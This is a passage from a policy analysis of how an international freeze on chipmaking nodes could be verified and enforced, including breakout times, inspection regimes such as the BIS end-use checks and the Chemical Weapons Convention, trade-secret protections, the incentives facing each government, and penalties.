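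Electricity use may not fall to zero when a fab closes, because its owner might keep the air filters and climate control running to protect the machines. If the fab shared a building with permitted lines, electricity data wouldn't help inspectors tell whether it had closed. They could instead seal the machines, or remove a part that the owner couldn't replace without ASML.

Scher and colleagues would end monitoring once the technical body had properly supervised a fab's closure or conversion. That seems too early if the cleanroom, power supply and water plant are still there, because the building would be well suited to a secret production line. Occasional visits afterwards would cost little.

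### Breakout time from one node to the next

In the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, breakout time meant the time Iran would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb if it abandoned the deal's limits. The deal restricted Iran's centrifuges and its stock of enriched uranium to keep that time at a year or more. It also required continuous monitoring of Iran's centrifuge production sites and approval for a wide range of nuclear-related purchases abroad. Baker considers this purchasing channel the deal's one new monitoring method. A freeze could use a similar channel for chipmaking tools.

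Breakout time is useful because it gives verification a target. If other governments need six months to notice a violation and six more to respond, a breakout time of two years leaves them a year to spare. If breakout takes only nine months, their response comes three months too late.

For a fab, breakout time would run from the decision to break the limit until the fab produced useful numbers of chips at the next node. Legal projects give some idea of how long each step takes:

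| Step | Evidence from legal projects | Could a violator avoid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Building a fab | About two years | Yes, by using a permitted fab |
| Getting and installing tools | Months, if the toolmaker cooperates | Yes, if the existing tools are good enough |
| Developing the process and raising yields | About three years from TSMC's announcement of A14 to planned production | Partly, if research stays legal |
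| Making the first batch of chips | Three months for a wafer at TSMC, eight for an Ascend chip including packaging | No |

Several steps can overlap, and the starting point matters more than any single one. These estimates combine the figures above with some guesswork:

| Violation | Likely breakout time |
|---|---|
| TSMC restarts 2 nm lines that it closed under a 3 nm ceiling, with the machines still in place | 6–12 months |
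| TSMC finishes A14, which it is already developing | 1–2 years |
| A leading chipmaker develops a node that nobody has worked on | 3–4 years |
| SMIC goes from N+3 to the density of TSMC's 5 nm process without EUV | About 3 years |
| A state without EUV machines reaches the 3 nm generation by building its own | Perhaps 10 years |

The first row shows a drawback of a strict freeze. Pushing the industry back from 2 nm to 3 nm would reduce the computing power of legal chips, but it would also make the next step easy for TSMC, whose engineers have taken that step before and would still know the process even if governments removed the machines. A ceiling at the newest working node would give longer warning, especially if it also stopped research on the next node.

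A violator would gain much less from breaking out of a node freeze than a country gains from its first nuclear bomb. Secretly converting 10,000 wafers a month from N3E to N2P would yield about as many transistors as 12,000 wafers a month at N3E. Adding legal 3 nm capacity would often be simpler. The incentive to cheat would be stronger if the treaty also capped wafer output, or if electricity were the main constraint, since N2P chips also use less power. Even then, a violator would need years of secret production to gain a large lead in computing power, so other governments would have more time to respond than the breakout estimates suggest.

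### A pause designed around breakout time

A September 2026 proposal would apply the logic of the Iran deal to AI models. Governments would first decide which abilities were too dangerous, such as fully automated AI research or serious help with biological weapons. They would then set the limit low enough that a skilled, well-funded violator would still need two to three years to reach those abilities. The margin is this long because the estimate could be badly wrong, and an error that cut three years to one would cut a one-year margin to four months.

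The limit would change with circumstances. A leaked algorithm that made training more efficient would shorten breakout time, so governments might lower the permitted level of AI ability or let each company own fewer chips. Under the proposal, these two limits are partly interchangeable, since a pause with better models and fewer chips could have the same breakout time as one with weaker models and twice as many chips. A further option in the proposal is to destroy the weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, of some of the most capable existing systems.

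A node freeze could help such a pause by slowing the growth in chip performance, but on its own it would do little to lengthen the breakout time to dangerous AI, because a violator could use existing chips. The proposal therefore also includes controls on existing chips. In the proposal, the EUV monopoly is useful mainly for keeping new chips from escaping those controls.

The same margin for error would be sensible for chipmaking, particularly because AI could speed up process engineering. Some evidence comes from ASML, which uses AI to bring new products to market sooner, correct for tiny temperature changes in its machines and diagnose faults at customers' fabs. The company does not report how much time this has saved, and its examples concern making and running tools rather than developing a complete process.

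AI might speed up process development mainly by reducing the number of trial rounds. If a wafer takes three months to process, engineers can run twelve rounds of trial and error in three years, each building on the last. Simulations that let them skip half of those rounds would cut the time to eighteen months. Faster analysis between rounds would save much less, because the wafers would still have to go through every machine. Fabs can rush a few test lots ahead of the others and test single steps separately, so the real minimum is shorter than this rough estimate.

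Inspectors would find it hard to keep an estimate of breakout time current. Today they could look at how long TSMC took to develop its latest node, but under a freeze there would be no new nodes to time. They would have to rely on indirect evidence, such as how quickly engineers raised yields on permitted nodes.

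## Consent, trade secrets and penalties

Inspectors can measure wafers only if they are allowed into the fab. A node freeze therefore needs governments to agree to inspections, keep allowing them after a dispute, and accept a penalty when inspectors find a violation. The United States already needs China's consent to check what happens to the sensitive goods it exports there, and it has had some success in forcing China to give it.

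### American checks in China

BIS export control officers carry out end-use checks by visiting foreign buyers, either before a shipment to confirm that the buyer is genuine or afterwards to look for the goods and see how the buyer uses them. In China, the Ministry of Commerce has to arrange the visit. It allowed none for over two years before October 2022, according to a BIS official quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024). Even when the ministry cooperated, it sometimes gave officers only half a day, a former Commerce Department official recalled in Export Compliance Daily (2022).

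In October 2022, BIS began to penalise companies whose governments refuse to allow checks. If a government blocks a check for 60 days, BIS puts the company on its Unverified List. Suppliers can then no longer use licence exceptions, and must get a signed statement from the company before shipping goods that need no licence. After another 60 days, BIS moves the company to the much stricter Entity List. Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists* describes these deadlines. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2022) added 31 Chinese organisations, including the memory maker YMTC, on the day the policy began. The same rule lets officials treat a company as a risk even if only its government is at fault.

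The threat worked. Within two months, a senior official saw a "change in attitude" at the Chinese ministry, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing ‘Better' End-Use Checks in China, Expects No Big Changes* (2022). BIS completed more than 130 checks in the first year. According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026), BIS selected 84 post-shipment checks in each of the fiscal years 2020 and 2021, 62 in 2022, 238 in 2023 and 174 in 2024. These figures include Hong Kong and count checks that BIS planned, which is probably why they don't fall to zero in the years when China allowed none.

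The 238 checks covered only one export shipment in 8,000. Most shipments are ordinary goods that don't need checking, so the auditors' other findings are more worrying. BIS never carried out 23 of the planned checks, on goods worth $1.75 million, and left another 76 unresolved past its own deadlines. Its managers learned of the backlog from the auditors. In 13 cases, BIS also failed to put Chinese parties with unsatisfactory results on its watch list.

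The Bureau of Industry and Security has eleven posts for export control officers worldwide, including two in Beijing and one in Hong Kong, according to its *Export Control Officer (ECO) Program*. Its *Annual Report to Congress* counts 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025. The officers did about 88% of them, or almost 150 each if every post was filled. A freeze might need up to 480 fab visits a year, but each would take a team of specialists and perhaps several days.

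A company on the Unverified List cooperates because it wants to keep buying American goods. This pressure is weaker on SMIC, which has been on the Entity List since 2020 and has less access to those goods left to lose. The current checks are also one-way, whereas a freeze would require the United States to let inspectors China trusts into Intel's fabs, including any that make chips for the Pentagon.

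### The chemical treaty's unused right

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gives every member the right to demand an inspection of any site in another member's territory. *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, the treaty text on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, sets the timetable. The accused state learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors land. It then has up to 36 hours to bring them to the edge of the site and another 72 to negotiate the boundary. It must let them in no later than 108 hours after they land, so five days can pass between notice and entry. The wait is shorter at a declared chemical plant, where the state has at most 24 hours to bring inspectors to the boundary and three hours to brief them.

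A five-day wait for access is too short to remove an EUV machine but long enough to hide a pilot run. Inspectors may watch the exits and examine departing vehicles, but the treaty exempts people and private cars leaving the site, and a box of 25 wafers would fit on a car's back seat. A freeze would need access within hours and searches of everyone who left, as Scher and colleagues propose in their draft treaty.

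No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention had used its right to request a challenge inspection by 2019, and no request has come to light since. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) called the right "uncharted territory" and argued that the United States and its allies should have requested an inspection in Syria in 2018 instead of launching air strikes.

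Governments have good reasons not to demand an inspection. The accuser may have to reveal how it got its information. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused looks innocent and may demand an inspection in return. The right to demand inspections may still deter cheating, but a lack of use is not evidence that it does. A freeze would do better to rely on frequent random visits, because they do not require an accusation.

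A government that admits inspectors can still weaken them by not paying its dues. According to *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026), the chemical weapons inspectorate is short of a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, mainly because the United States hasn't paid its dues. It may have to pause the destruction of banned munitions in Syria. Its whole annual budget is less than the price of one EUV machine, so chipmaking countries could easily afford a similar body, but they would need to fund it so that no single member could cut off the money.

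### Secrets that are also the evidence

The Chemical Weapons Convention protects commercial and military secrets through "managed access". The host country may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit which rooms inspectors enter. It may also restrict sample analysis to whether listed chemicals are present. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that anything it keeps from inspectors is not being used to violate the treaty.

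This works at a chemical plant because the company's secrets are mostly separate from the evidence inspectors need. A company can hide its pesticide formula while inspectors test for nerve agent. In a fab, the dimensions, masks and recipes that identify a process are also what the company most wants to protect, so inspectors would learn little if TSMC could cover them all.

Recipes are valuable because a rival can buy the same machines but not the years of experiments that showed how to use them. An inspector who remembered one etching gas or the order of a few steps could save a competitor months of work. Scher and colleagues accept the risk of leaks as a drawback of their agreement. Leaks would also undermine the purpose of a node freeze, because inspectors who examined 2 nm development would learn how to make the chips that the freeze forbids. CXMT has hired engineers from Korean and American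 memory makers, which shows how readily such knowledge moves between firms.

The chemical treaty's first protection is to keep inspectors neutral by barring anyone from the accusing or accused state. In chipmaking, that rule wouldn't ensure neutrality, because most people who can interpret a fab's records have worked for TSMC, Samsung, Intel or one of their suppliers. However, chipmakers already let ASML's engineers work inside competing companies' fabs, because a supplier that leaked secrets would lose customers. To discourage poaching, an inspectorate could offer long careers and ban its staff from joining a chipmaker for several years after they left, but this wouldn't stop a government from planting a spy.

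Sealed instruments would limit what an inspector could learn. A microscope could measure the gate pitch and cell height on a wafer, calculate the transistor density and display only "pass" or "fail". Nuclear researchers have built similar devices, called information barriers, to examine warheads without revealing their design. Because the host might suspect a hidden transmitter and the inspectors might suspect the host of rigging the result, the two sides could build several identical instruments, let the host take some apart and let the inspectors choose which of the rest to use.

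The limit in the instrument has to stay fixed. If inspectors could change it, they could work out the density almost exactly by halving the possible range with each test. Seven yes-or-no answers would narrow a range of 100 to 230 million transistors per mm² to one about 1 million wide. With a fixed limit, repeating the test on the same process would reveal nothing more.

With only a yes-or-no result, nobody can see why a wafer failed. Ahmad and Wagner at first mistook a strip of memory for logic, and a sealed instrument could make the same mistake without anyone noticing. A failed test should therefore lead to a fuller examination by a small team. The sealed instrument mainly protects secrets about unreleased chips, since anyone can buy a chip already on sale and measure its density.

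These protections suit a density limit much better than a ban on development. A density limit can be checked by testing a finished row of transistors with an instrument. Under a ban on development, somebody would have to read the chipmaker's records to tell whether an etching experiment was meant to improve yield or prepare the next node, and chipmakers would resist that most.

### Who gains from which ceiling

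Governments would also disagree about where to stop. The table compares a standstill, in which each firm keeps its current process, with a common ceiling at TSMC's 3 nm generation.

| Government | Standstill | Common ceiling at 3 nm |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Its chip designers keep TSMC's 2 nm process, but Intel stays behind TSMC | Its designers lose 2 nm, and SMIC may legally advance |
| China | SMIC stays at less than half of TSMC's best density | SMIC may double its density, if it can get the tools |
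| Taiwan | TSMC keeps its lead | TSMC closes its 2 nm lines, and rivals can catch up |
| South Korea | Samsung stays behind TSMC in logic | Samsung also gives up 2 nm but can draw level |
| Japan | Its newcomer, Rapidus, has no established process to keep | Rapidus can't make the 2 nm chips it was founded to make |
| Netherlands | ASML loses much of the market for its newest machines | The same, but China may become a larger customer |

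China and the United States would therefore prefer opposite rules. Beijing would have little reason to let inspectors into SMIC to enforce a standstill that kept SMIC behind. Washington would find it hard to accept a common ceiling that let SMIC double its transistor density while TSMC made no advance. The obvious bargain is to sell China the tools to reach the ceiling in return for inspections, but Congress is moving to restrict tool sales further with the MATCH Act, and China could buy the tools and then leave the agreement.

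The United States could also freeze its own fabs and press its allies to follow. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the country paused AI development on its own, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. It would have more time in chipmaking, since SMIC is about five years behind TSMC. But American companies would bear the cost at once, and the administration wants chipmaking to grow faster.

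Taiwan has most of the relevant fabs, but it isn't a member of the United Nations, and Beijing would object to its signing a treaty as a state. Nuclear inspections offer a way around this, because the International Atomic Energy Agency has inspected Taiwan's nuclear sites for decades under an agreement that also involves the United States. Taiwan's leaders would still worry that a freeze could let Intel and Samsung match TSMC, which would weaken the "silicon shield", the protection Taiwan gets from other countries' dependence on its chips.

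South Korea might benefit from a freeze on logic chips alone, since chip designers would look to its high-bandwidth memory for further gains. A freeze on memory would give CXMT time to catch up with SK Hynix and Samsung.

For Japan and the Netherlands, the terms on tools matter most. Without a cap on capacity, chipmakers could still fill new fabs with existing models from ASML and Tokyo Electron. But the treaty could allow EUV machines only as replacements, as the sample clause would if its annex listed them. ASML would then have no reason to build the roughly 85 it plans for 2027. The Dutch government is already trying to stop an American bill that would hurt ASML's sales in China, and a strict freeze would cost the company far more than that bill.

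### Phones, cars and science

Moving from N3E to N2P, TSMC's improved 2 nm process, cuts power use by 36% at the same speed. If a phone's processor accounts for a third of the energy the phone uses, the new process would make its battery last about 14% longer. A 3 nm ceiling would deny phone owners that gain, or a faster processor if the phone's maker preferred speed. Phone makers would also have to compete with AI companies for a larger share of the same 3 nm wafers.

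Cars would lose less, because most of their chips control things like windows, brakes and engines and are made on older nodes. The exceptions are the central computers that process camera images and assist the driver, whose work benefits from newer nodes.

A freeze could hurt scientific computing more than AI. AI designers have made up for slow progress in manufacturing partly by calculating with 4-bit numbers, but simulations of weather or molecules often need 64 bits to keep errors from building up, so they have fewer substitutes for a better process. After a five-year freeze, a new supercomputer might do about half as much work with the same electricity as one built on the nodes that would otherwise have been available. A laboratory could make up the difference by buying twice as many chips and paying for twice the power, but it would have to compete with AI companies for the wafers and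 might not get enough.

Governments could soften this by reserving or subsidising wafers for science, but exempting scientific chips from the ceiling would require letting a fab develop the next node.

### Fines and prison sentences

In February 2026, Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million under American export law for sending chipmaking equipment to a company on the Entity List. The fine was the legal maximum and the second-largest penalty of its kind that BIS has imposed. Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement* gives the maximum as twice the value of the deal or about $374,000 per violation, so the equipment was worth roughly $126 million. A fab that sells 30,000 wafers a month at $20,000 each would take in $252 million in less than two weeks.

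The same formula would punish sales of forbidden wafers heavily but pilot runs lightly. Suppose half of a fab's sales revenue is profit. A fine of twice the revenue would then be four times the profit, so cheating would pay only if the chance of a fine was below 25%. A pilot run sells nothing, so only the flat amount would apply. Even if officials counted each of 100 test wafers as a separate violation, the fine would be about $37 million, which is tiny compared with the cost of a new node. The enforcement official quoted by Free Press Journal thinks the present limits are too low to deter violations, and Congress may raise them, according to CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties*.

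Prison may frighten executives more than fines do. American prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers to China unlawfully, and each faces up to 20 years in prison. Both punishments require a government willing to impose them. The American government could fine TSMC, which has fabs and customers in America, but it couldn't collect from SMIC, and the Chinese government could reimburse SMIC for any fine it did pay. American prosecutors wouldn't bring a case against Intel for breaking the limit if their own government wanted it to.

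### Penalties against a great power

Toolmakers could stop servicing a violator's machines within days, so this is the most practical penalty against Taiwan or South Korea. It would be weaker against China, whose fabs are preparing for a cut-off, and harder to use against the United States, which could retaliate by blocking shipments of Cymer's light sources to ASML.

Trade sanctions have a similar problem. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) warned countries that tolerate evasion of American chip controls that they could face import restrictions and tighter licensing. A country like Malaysia has to take that seriously, but China can retaliate, and CNA's *China slams new US chip curbs, vows 'necessary measures'* (2026) reports that it has threatened to. In June, China had already put ten American organisations,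 including the rare-earth miner MP Materials, on its own export control list. No one in any country may now pass them Chinese goods that have military uses, according to Morgan Lewis' *Recent China Export Control Actions Signal Active Enforcement for Rare Earths* (2026).

Such threats may already restrain the United States, which added 131 China-related names to the Entity List in 2025, about half as many as the year before. WTO Center's *As Trump reins in China tech curbs* discusses this slowdown alongside China's growing use of its own controls, but the timing doesn't prove that one caused the other. The United Nations could hardly take over enforcement, because the United States and China can both veto sanctions in the Security Council.

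Diplomatic penalties are weaker still. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention took away Syria's voting rights in April 2021 after years of non-compliance. According to FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, serious work on an inventory of Syria's remaining weapons began only in 2025, after the Assad government fell. Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026) reports that members restored the rights in July 2026. A great power could ignore this penalty indefinitely, given that a small, isolated government ignored it for more than three years.

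The draft by Scher and colleagues allows force as a last resort. In a post on countries that stay outside it, the MIRI Technical Governance Team describes "protective actions" against anyone moving towards superintelligence. These escalate from sanctions to cyberattacks, then to the seizure or disabling of hardware and, in extreme cases, to destruction. The team thinks this is justified because it expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction.

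That reasoning doesn't apply to a fab that has moved from 3 nm to 2 nm. The violator would get only about 20% more transistors from each wafer, and nobody would risk a nuclear war over that. Both sides would know this, so the threat would not deter a violation. The team's own examples also concern weaker states. Other countries have repeatedly sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, while North Korea endured heavy sanctions and built nuclear weapons anyway.

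A more credible response to a violation is to let the other members exceed the limit too. If China broke a 3 nm ceiling, TSMC could restart its 2 nm lines in perhaps 6 to 12 months, and Taiwan and Washington would probably be glad to allow it. China has no equivalent response to an American violation, because permission to go beyond 3 nm wouldn't help SMIC until it can reach 3 nm. China would have to restrict rare earth exports or leave the treaty instead. This gives Beijing another reason to demand chipmaking tools before signing.

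### Countries that stay out

The MIRI team argues that an agreement can work without every country. Countries that join would deny non-members AI chips and the equipment to make them, and would ban imports of their AI services. Members would get access to supervised computing power, and poorer members would get help with costs. Non-members' existing chips would gradually wear out or become obsolete.

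This argument is stronger for a node freeze than for a ban on AI research. A researcher who moves to a non-member country needs only computers to continue, whereas a process engineer needs an EUV machine, a fab and thousands of colleagues. If the United States, China, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands all joined, and Germany controlled Zeiss's mirrors, no other country could reach the leading edge for many years. Members would mainly have to stop their own companies from building fabs abroad, which they could do by tracking chipmaking tools.

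The coalition is much weaker if one of those countries stays out. Without Taiwan, the freeze would miss the most important fabs. Without the United States, Intel could continue with the EUV machines it already owns, and American toolmakers could support it. The Dutch could refuse to sell Intel new machines, but they would risk losing Cymer's light sources.

A coalition without China could hold a 3 nm ceiling into the 2030s before SMIC overtook it, since SMIC might need ten years to reach the 3 nm generation with Chinese EUV machines. But the coalition's lead would shrink every year, and companies such as Intel and TSMC would cite each new Chinese process as a reason to end the freeze. Allies already disagree about less demanding measures. BIS's annual report to Congress says that partners' controls on chipmaking tools still don't match American ones.

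A member could also leave. The MIRI draft would require a departing state to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large clusters of AI chips. A freeze could similarly require it to return or disable any tools it had bought as a member. A small country might comply under pressure, but a great power could keep the tools. If it already had a more advanced process ready, it could be making the forbidden chips before the 12 months were over.
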